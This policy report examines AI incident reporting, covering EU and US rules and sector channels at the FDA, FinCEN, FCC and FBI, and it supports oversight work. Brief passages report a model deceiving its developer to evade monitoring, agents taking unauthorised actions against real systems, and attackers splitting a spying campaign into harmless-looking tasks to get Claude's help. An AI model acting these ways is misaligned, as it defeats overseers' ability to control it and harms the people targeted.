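In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted a mandatory scheme for general-purpose AI, so Britain still had none. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still pressing the issue that September, when it published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents.

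In the United States, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ross and two colleagues introduced in June, contains some of the ideas from CSET and the Federation of American Scientists. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary NIST programme with common definitions and a national database. Croxton and colleagues wanted a voluntary programme hosted by NIST, but the bill omits the compulsory reports in CSET's design. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

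NTIA's incident registry had not become a working national system either. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect and analyse AI incidents at scale did not yet exist, and that the federated network the AI Incident Database was meant to join had still not formed after eight years. California and the EU require reports of only the most serious cases. McGregor now advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and companies have less reason to fear product liability claims.

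The Future Society continued to develop its proposal. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on the institutions that serious incidents would require. A second House bill comes closer to the compulsory reporting in The Future Society's proposal. It would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

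The White House acted before Congress did. In October 2026 its task force, which had told AI companies to report incidents immediately, put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The next day NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The reporting process is for developers, so a bank or hospital supplier with a faulty product would still report to its own regulator, if it reported at all.

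## The view that oversight must watch the model itself

In the earlier example, a central hub could trace invented figures to one model update only because three firms reported their errors. The developer could have found the fault without those reports, because it knows when it changed the model, can test the new version, and usually has records of customers' questions and the model's answers.

Supporters of model-level reporting argue that a single warning from a developer or an outside tester could protect the hospital, the bank and the telephone company, perhaps before any of them had an error to report.

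### Four differences from older AI

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contains much of the reasoning behind this view, although Wang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from it. They compare general-purpose models with task-specific AI, which developers build to predict one kind of outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Regulators of lending, hiring and housing applied sector rules to such systems for years. Wang and colleagues identify four differences, each of which removes something those rules relied on.

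The first is generality. Task-specific tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so regulators know roughly what to look for. A general-purpose model can screen tenants, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and each use has its own risks. A housing regulator can judge the tenant screening but does not see the model's other uses.

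General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. A lender can test a credit-scoring system on old loans whose outcomes it knows. That test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its scores on general benchmarks are often a poor guide to its performance in a particular job. Its behaviour can also change greatly with the wording of the instructions or with fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose). A sector regulator that approves a product after testing therefore has less reason to trust the result once the product changes.

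Third, these models raise legal problems that task-specific AI seldom did, including defamation, cloned voices and help with biological weapons. These problems fall under separate bodies of law with their own experts, and regulators who learned to oversee AI in lending or hiring may have no authority over them.

Finally, with general-purpose AI, more companies stand between the developer and the harm. The developer of a task-specific tool often works with the customer and knows how the customer will use it. With a general-purpose model, one firm may fine-tune it and another may build it into a product. A regulator that starts with the last firm then has to trace the harm back through the others, and it may be impossible to separate the original model's contribution from the later changes.

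Wang and colleagues nevertheless want most regulation to address uses and consequences. Rules for models tend to depend on technical measures, such as the computing power used in training, which are poor guides to harm and easy to avoid. As an example, they cite EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA, which seed producers avoided by using chemicals and radiation, methods that cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules on uses were impractical, the harm was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceeded the costs.

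This objection has less force against reporting than against restrictions. Before anyone decides whether to restrict a model, its developer can report that it can forge payslips. But a reporting law still has to define which developers it covers, and the laws passed so far often use a computing threshold to do that.

The companies that sell access to a model also have the only logs broad enough to show what people do with it across all fields. A Brookings commentary of January 2024, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, pointed out that governments can require regulated industries to list their uses of AI, and researchers can survey users. But neither method captures much private use, and people are unlikely to admit to misuse in a survey.

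### Two reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which the Act classifies mainly by their use, for example in critical infrastructure. Those reports normally go to national authorities.

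The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 allows two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for any other serious incident.

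Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

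Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

No one is required to combine the two streams of incident reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* that the reports go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to consolidate or publish them. The July amendment reduced this separation slightly, because a defined class of providers now sends Article 73 reports directly to the AI Office. But a developer could still report a fault to the AI Office while a hospital supplier reported an injury from the same fault to a national authority, and no rule would require anyone to compare the two reports.

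In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) identified a related weakness in the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73, which assumed that an incident involves one system and one event. They wanted the final version to cover harm that builds up over many events or arises when several AI systems interact. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents.

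### Who else requires reports

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen countries that have no developer of the most advanced models, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. According to the paper, outside the EU, no binding duty for providers to report serious AI incidents is currently in force.

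California imposes such a duty through SB 53, a 2025 law. Schwab and colleagues exclude the United States and China from their survey, and name SB 53 among the laws they leave out, so their claim is true of the places they studied but not worldwide.

In April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues listed California and, from 2027, New York as the only other jurisdictions with mandatory AI-specific reporting. That list also seems too short, since Wei and Heim had already counted China in 2025. Illinois has since joined these jurisdictions, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

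The survey found few strong rules on incident reporting elsewhere. It identified 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reports, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents. South Korea has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but its only provision on incident reports is in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

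Some countries have instead adapted sector channels to record AI use. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial institutions to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes, so that its analysts can retrieve those cases later. This favours sector oversight, since a small change to an existing form can preserve a clue about the AI tool involved.

But Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their sample that required reports to be combined across developers or compared across models. Under each duty, one organisation reports on what it controls. If the same failure appeared in several developers' models, or several products harmed the same group of people, no body would be responsible for noticing. Moving the reports from sectors to developers does not solve this by itself.

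### California's law and the federal bills

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
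- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets this level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

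Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is harmed. New York's law uses the same definition.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep California's four categories but require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was killed or injured. Developers would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public could also report incidents in confidence. An earlier draft gave developers 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

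Roughly every three months, large developers would also send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This could give the government information about a model before any customer had used it.

The bill does little to pass any of this on to sector regulators. It limits access to officials with a specific need to know, lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, and provides for an annual report of anonymous, aggregated information to Congress and the president. Its reporting section does not mention the regulators of banks, medicines or telephone networks.

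| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
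| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Commerce Department | 72 hours, and 24 hours to law enforcement if danger is imminent |

None of these rules would clearly cover the update that invented doses, fees and discounts, because it did no serious harm. The developer might find the fault first but have no duty to tell a regulator.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The House referred the bill to committee in July. OpenAI's leadership endorsed the plan in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent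 audits of AI models*. The bill faces the same January deadline as the other bills.

A narrower bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reported that Moran hoped a separate reporting bill would more easily win bipartisan support. The Senate has moved no faster than the House. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

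Passing a law might not settle what developers have to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that terms such as "loss of control" have no agreed test. It compares "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law, officials had still not settled which incidents had to be reported.

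### Sharing, reporting and responding

A reporting duty is also only one way a regulator might hear from a developer. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, presented slides titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The slides distinguish these three activities by purpose, timing and direction.

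Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. In the payslip example, the developer could have used it to tell lenders in February that its model could copy a payslip from one photograph.

Incident reporting is a formal notice of what has happened, usually sent one way from a company to an authority, within a fixed period after a qualifying incident. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage. It involves the affected parties and starts as soon as someone identifies the incident. An example would be the developer withdrawing the payslip feature while lenders began to check salaries with employers.

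In its slides, the Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. It also warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a reporting duty. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so its preference for voluntary sharing is unsurprising. Its concern about accidental triggers is still reasonable, because a developer would probably share fewer early warnings if each one could trigger a legal deadline.

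The Forum runs a channel for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. Competing developers may also worry about antitrust law when they share information. A Senate bill introduced in July addresses how that law applies to sharing information about the risks of advanced models (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

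Information sharing matters most to a regulator that hopes to learn of a capability before it causes harm. The laws in force mainly require the second activity, and mostly after serious harm.

### What developers' own records can show

Several developers publish reports on how people have misused their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe, the attackers hid the purpose of the work by dividing it into tasks that looked harmless, so that Claude would carry them out.

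A bank that discovered such an intrusion might tell its supervisor, and a chemical company might tell a cybersecurity agency. Each would have evidence from its own network, but not the attackers' instructions to Claude or a list of the other targets. In this campaign, Anthropic could see that the same operators were targeting several industries and using its model to do so. It could also see failed attempts, which a target might never notice.

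However, Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the campaign would not clearly have been reportable under the draft Article 73 guidelines, because the harm came from many small tasks rather than a single event.

Developers can also count conversations that nobody complains about. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put this at more than 1.2 million people. When they searched the public AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two for 2024 and 17 for 2025.

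OpenAI's estimate gives a sense of how many people are at risk, which a regulator could not work out from 17 news stories. It does not show how often the model caused harm, since a user can express suicidal thoughts and receive a good answer.

Other figures could reveal trends. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might weaken people's ability to think or act for themselves. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but that the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic use overlapping but different categories, so nobody can yet combine the two companies' figures.

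### Developers choose what to tell

Developers decide what to publish in their misuse reports. A company has good reasons to describe an attack it stopped, but fewer to describe one it missed or a product that made its users worse off. Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed test failures that the company had not previously made public, which shows that important incidents can stay private for a time.

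Legal duties leave some of this discretion in place. The EU's code of practice recognises near misses, but the developer judges whether they are serious enough to matter, and so whether anyone else hears of them. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss reaches the AI Office soonest through an update to the developer's safety documents, and only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

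Outside testing is the usual answer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, itself found nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, and published an account in July 2026. But the institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order changes. Private testers also depend on voluntary access, often for days rather than weeks. Briefings such as those on Anthropic's Mythos model, and government access before release, may also help, but they still depend heavily on the developer's cooperation.

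The FRONTIER Act would require each of the very largest developers to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, give it unredacted records and receive an assessment at least every six months. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. The developer would still choose the verifier, so the bill also requires annual reports on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Even a fully independent verifier would mainly look for catastrophes, so it might give little attention to problems with payslips.

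### Developers rarely see the final harm

A developer can see that someone asked its model to make a payslip, but it usually can't see whether a lender accepted it. The request might have come from a forger, a film designer or a payroll company testing a template. If the law requires a report only after harm occurs, the developer may not know it has anything to report.

Gomez and colleagues identify a basic flaw in the EU and California rules, most of which require reporting only after harm has occurred. They propose a short list of events that must be reported immediately, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. International health rules already do this for smallpox, requiring notification of a single case even if nobody else is ill.

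They also object that the rules treat each incident separately. They wrote their own criteria, which included a step for grouping incidents with a common cause, and tested them on ten incidents, asking whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, at what step, and on what evidence. In two cases, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, the alarm depended on the grouping. The deepfakes came from the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Any one image might have seemed too minor to report.

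This tested the researchers' own criteria and did not measure how many incidents the laws miss. The legal gap is still easy to confirm, because California's threshold for catastrophic harm refers to a "single incident". Sector regulation is ahead of the rules for models in this respect, since EU rules require financial companies to add up technology incidents that share a root cause.

Developers' monitoring also misses some failures in their own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that relied on its logs alone would have missed many of these or found them later. Developers therefore also need customer complaints, and sector regulators may hold some of the most useful ones.

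### Models that run on private computers

A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no record of how people use their own copies. It can test the model before release and describe its capabilities, but it can't count the payslips that people later forge with the model. It also can't correct a fault in copies already downloaded.

This could make developers' figures misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose forgers make 1,000 payslips a month with a commercial model. The developer blocks their accounts, and the forgers switch to a downloaded model for 700 of them. The developer's count falls to 300, which looks like a success, but lenders still receive 1,000 forgeries a month, and only the lenders' reports would show this.

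Computing thresholds leave a similar gap. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still forge documents well, and its developer would have no duty under California's law even if it kept perfect logs. The first sign of this kind of harm may still be a rise in reports to a banking regulator.

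## What the regulators' incident records contain

Whether a banking regulator could trace that rise to a model depends on what the reports contain. The main reporting channels in finance, medicine, telephony and data protection let people describe what happened, but none requires them to give the name and version of the AI model involved. The FBI's complaint centre comes closest, because its analysts now label complaints that mention AI.

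The table gives the main rules for each channel. All are American except the breach notice under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | AI use, model name or version | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report (FinCEN) | Banks and other financial institutions, by law | Suspected crime, for banks usually involving at least $5,000 | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | No field, but the narrative may mention it | FinCEN, law enforcement and financial regulators |
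| CFPB complaint | Consumers, by choice | A problem with a financial product | None for the consumer; companies usually have 15 days to respond | No field, but the description may mention it | The CFPB, the company and other agencies; the public sees part of it |
| FDA device report | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, by law; others by choice | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers and importers, also some malfunctions | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases; 10 working days for hospitals | Product details, but no field for an AI model inside the product | The FDA and the public, without patients' details |
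| FCC complaint | Consumers, by choice | Unwanted calls, billing or service problems | None for the consumer; 30 days for a company to answer a complaint the FCC forwards | No field | The FCC and the company; the public sees basic data |
| Call tracing | Phone companies that carried the call, on request | A suspected illegal call | 24 hours | No field | The tracing group, the FCC and law enforcement |
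| GDPR breach notice | The organisation responsible for the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Not required | The data protection authority |
| Health department breach notice | Healthcare providers and insurers, by law | A breach of unsecured health information | 60 days for 500 or more people; otherwise 60 days after the year ends | No field | The department; the public sees a summary of large breaches |
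| FBI complaint | Victims or their helpers, by choice | Suspected internet crime | None | A label for any mention of AI, but no model | The FBI and other law enforcement |

The hypothetical model update described earlier could lead to reports in three of these channels. Someone might report the wrong dose to the FDA, a bank customer might complain to the CFPB about the misquoted fee, and a telephone customer might complain to the FCC about a discount they never received. Each record would include a company, a date and a problem. An analyst with all three could see that the problems began within about ten days of each other, but the records would not reliably show that the companies used the same model.

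### Banks and their customers

A suspicious activity report combines tick-boxes with a written narrative. In the payslip example, a lender could tick the box for questionable or false documentation and describe the payslip in the narrative. The form also has fields for technical traces, such as internet addresses and file names, which might help investigators link two applications from the same forger.

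The suspicious activity report that banks file with FinCEN has no box for the software that produced a document. FinCEN has partly worked around this by asking banks to include a search term in reports that involve deepfakes, but a bank will include the term only if it suspects a deepfake.

The reporting rule covers attempted transactions as well as completed ones, so a lender that catches a forgery before paying out may still have to report it. This makes the rule better for detection than one based on losses. The deadline is less helpful, because a lender that spots a forged payslip on 3 June has until 3 July to file, and longer if it cannot identify a suspect. FinCEN may therefore see little of June's rise in forgeries until July.

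These reports concern suspected crimes, so a chat service that misquotes fees would not normally lead to one. The misled customer could complain to the CFPB by choosing the product and problem from lists and describing what happened. The CFPB publishes complaints without customers' names and includes the description if the customer agrees.

Anyone can therefore search those descriptions for a word such as "chatbot". The search would find descriptions from customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot and mentioned it. It would seldom find the name of the model, because most customers have no way to learn it.

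Regulators also have uneven access to each other's records. A medical regulator can read the complaints that the CFPB publishes, but it has no routine access to suspicious activity reports, and banks are not allowed to tell suspects that they have filed one. These reports contain bank investigators' detailed descriptions of suspected fraud, but they are among the hardest records for other sectors to use.

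### Telephone calls

A complaint to the FCC about an unwanted call can include the number, the time, and whether the voice was live or recorded. A cloned voice that answers questions fits neither description well, and a victim who believed it was real would presumably choose "live".

Call tracing produces better evidence. The Industry Traceback Group, a private consortium that the FCC has designated for this work, asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company passed it the call. The group then asks that company the same question, and continues along the chain until it reaches the company that let the call onto the network.

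Investigators can use phone companies' records to link thousands of calls to one source, which they can seldom do with separate complaints. But these records consist of numbers, times and routes, so investigators may find a caller without learning how the caller produced the voice. To learn that, they would need to question the caller, seize equipment or obtain records from the service that made the audio.

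### Breach notices

Breach notices concern personal data that someone has lost, altered, stolen or seen without permission. Under the GDPR, an organisation must describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response. It can supply these details in stages, and it does not have to report what tools the attacker used.

Such notices may be more useful for ruling out a model than for finding one. With a 72-hour deadline, the payroll company's notice in the payslip example could have been available in March, three months before the banking regulator needed it.

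The US health department's rule allows slower reporting of small breaches. Suppose a clinic's AI note-taking tool sends one patient's notes to another patient in January 2026. The clinic must tell the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach, but it can wait until 1 March 2027 to tell the department. If the same fault affected a few patients at each of a hundred clinics, the department might not see the pattern for more than a year.

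The US health department's public list of healthcare data breaches covers only those that affect at least 500 people. It gives the general type of breach, such as hacking or unauthorised disclosure, and where the information was, such as in email or on a server. It also shows whether a supplier was involved, which could suggest where to look for a common cause. Breaches outside healthcare mostly fall under state laws, which differ on when breaches must be reported and to whom.

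### What the FDA's device reports capture

The FDA collects more technical detail than most of these bodies do. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The rule therefore covers some near misses, possibly including the wrong dose that the nurse corrected in the earlier example.

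The form has a field for a model number, but this means the product's model, such as the model of an infusion pump. A product identifier can also include a software version. The report might then show that the supplier's tool was at version 4.2, but not that the supplier had connected it to a new general-purpose model.

The codes for types of fault are also broad. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an international coding system with 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which covers all software, both conventional and AI.

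The reports do not reliably identify AI products, so researchers start with lists of FDA-authorised devices and search for matching reports. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of those reports, 594 involved two product types, a laboratory machine that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

That does not show that these products were unusually dangerous, because their makers may have reported more conscientiously or the products may have had more users. At the other extreme, a system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

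Many reports lacked basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 21.9% for devices generally. Without a date, an analyst cannot tell whether a fault began before or after an update. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30% of the AI reports, compared with 12.7% for devices generally, and none of the 943 AI reports gave the event's location. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more, but users did not reply or refused to help.

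The recorded outcomes could mislead too. Only two reports were classed as deaths. Both involved the glucose monitor, and neither suggested that the device was responsible. Another report concerned heart analysis software that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer classed the event as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. A count of injuries and deaths would include all three as possible AI failures.

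Babic and colleagues also describe faults that no one can detect from a single case. Suppose a device predicts that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong overall, but no doctor can call any one prediction a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. To find the fault, someone has to compare many predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. Doctors may also ignore a tool that is merely unhelpful without reporting it.

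One proposal is that device manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. These updates could reveal a gradual decline in performance before it causes an injury. They would also give the FDA some of the information that supporters of model-level reporting want. However, the information would still come from the device manufacturer and might not cover a model bought from someone else.

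Other studies found reports for only a small share of AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 devices, found 489 reports about 36 of them, or 5.2%. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Ren and colleagues, using data up to August 2024, matched reports to 52 of 903 devices, or 5.8%. The studies draw on much the same FDA records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

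A low share could mean that the devices are safe, that few people use them or that users do not report problems. Recalls offer a partial check. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that only 14 of the 43 had a matching FDA report. Even after they added safety notices from 18 European countries, 22 of the recalled devices had no matching record.

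Some of those gaps are harmless. A manufacturer may find a fault in its own tests and recall the product before it hurts anyone, and a search by name can miss reports that spell the name differently. Manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with an FDA report and about 3% of the others, so the reports are informative. But a regulator that relied on reports alone would have had no warning about most of the recalled products.

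Reports coded as problems with how people used a device were associated with a higher risk of recall, as were reports coded as having insufficient information. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few recalls. Still, an uninformative report may be a reason to investigate, and an automated search for clear descriptions of AI faults would overlook it.

In 2021 a unit of Johnson & Johnson announced that it had added AI to a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the announcement. Investigators can use the announcement date to divide the reports into before and after, but they would also need to know how many operations used the system in each period.

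A supplier may switch to a new general-purpose model without announcing it. Most devices in these studies were built for a narrow task, such as reading one kind of scan, so the studies probably understate how hard it would be to trace a fault in a general-purpose model that many products share.

The FDA is making its reports easier to search. In March 2026 it launched a single system to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. It planned to include medical devices by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Real-time publication could help outside researchers notice clusters sooner, and the single system brings together the agency's reports on drugs, devices and foods.

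The change does little to fill in missing facts. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that the duties to submit device reports stay the same, except that the system no longer supports some codes. It also warns that the FDA's new methods of processing reports may affect what appears in the database. A researcher who sees a jump in reports in 2026 would have to check whether the devices had changed or only the processing.

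### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's complaint centre takes complaints about many kinds of internet crime, so in one sense it already pools reports. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* includes its first count of complaints related to AI. The centre received 22,364 of these, with losses of about $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. AI-related complaints made up about 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses.

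They appeared in all 26 crime types the centre lists, from investment fraud to ransomware. This supports the idea that AI can affect many kinds of crime at once, but the figures do not show how many models were involved or whether any one model was common.

A victim, or someone acting for the victim, describes the crime in a complaint on the centre's website. Where appropriate, an analyst reviews the complaint, assigns one crime type and adjusts the reported loss. The complaint can also receive labels for the medium or tool involved. The label "AI Related" means that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence.

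This definition is broad enough that the count can include crimes in which AI played no part. If a swindler sells shares in a fictitious AI company, the victim's account will mention AI even if the swindler wrote every message by hand. The count can also miss crimes that depended on AI. If a swindler uses AI to write thousands of persuasive messages, a victim who doesn't suspect this may not mention AI.

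The second error is probably larger, though nobody can measure it from these complaints. The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It cites losses of about $632 million in investment complaints with a reported link to AI, compared with more than $8 billion for investment fraud overall. But that difference would also exist if most of the swindlers had not used AI. To estimate how many cases victims miss, investigators would have to examine a sample of complaints that do not mention AI.

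AI appeared in about 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger, but in 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Younger people may be quicker to suspect AI, or they may face different crimes. Extortion, for example, makes up a much larger share of complaints from minors.

The average loss was about $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and makes up a larger share of the AI complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall.

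Even those comparisons are rough. The AI complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496, below the reported total of 22,364, and their losses come to about $799 million. The FBI does not explain the difference. Its complaint totals for all crimes also exceed the sum of the listed types, so many complaints may have no type in the published tables.

The FBI's first-year count of AI-related crime cannot show whether such crime is rising, because the FBI did not record the category in 2023 or 2024. Its three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over marks those years as not captured, and cases may have occurred then without being counted in this category.

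The 2026 count can be compared with the 2025 count, but changes in public awareness could distort the comparison. Suppose AI played a part in 100,000 complaints each year. If 22% of those victims mentioned it in 2025 and 33% in 2026, the count would rise from 22,000 to 33,000 with no change in the crimes. News coverage or a public warning about deepfakes might cause such a shift.

A rise in complaints can be misleading, as an older category shows. Phishing and spoofing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while those from people of all ages fell from about 299,000 to 191,561. A change in how the centre recorded complaints therefore seems a likelier explanation than AI-written messages for much of the rise among older people.

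The centre could make the AI label more useful by separating a victim's guess from firmer evidence, such as a recording or a suspect's admission. It could also have investigators check a random sample of complaints each year for signs of AI, whether or not the victim mentioned it. That would cost more than keyword searches but give a less distorted trend. GAO found that federal agencies had not agreed on a definition of a scam, so comparisons between agencies would remain difficult.

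### A form with the model's name and version

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a reporting template that addresses many of these gaps. It has separate fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, and its deployment configuration. The deployment configuration is how an organisation has set up the system, including how much it can do without a person and which outside tools it can use. People reporting an incident can complete these fields for each system that may have contributed to it.

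Earlier designs emphasise this combination less. The European Commission's form identifies a product by its database number, serial or batch number, and software versions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts more weight on how people were using the system and whether several systems interacted. CSET's design includes detailed technical documents about the model.

The template also records dates in more detail than many existing forms. It has separate entries for when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal. Reporters can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. With separate start and detection dates, an analyst could connect faults that began after the same update even if the companies discovered them weeks apart.

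The fields for model name and version have an asterisk, which usually means an answer is required, but the field for deployment configuration does not. The name and version fields have no "unknown" option, although under the paper's own principles, reports should allow for uncertainty. A reporter who does not know the version might leave the field blank, guess or give up on the form. A wrong version could be worse than a blank because it could send investigators to the wrong developer.

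A bank could complete most of the template when its own chat service fails. It knows what the service is for, which accounts it can open and when customers began to complain. If the bank buys access to a model directly from a developer, its technical records may show the model and version that produced each answer. If it buys a finished chat product, it may know only the supplier's name and have to ask the supplier for the rest.

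If the same bank reported a forged payslip, it would usually have to leave the fields about the model blank. Making those fields compulsory would not change this, since the people who know which model was used have a strong reason to hide it.

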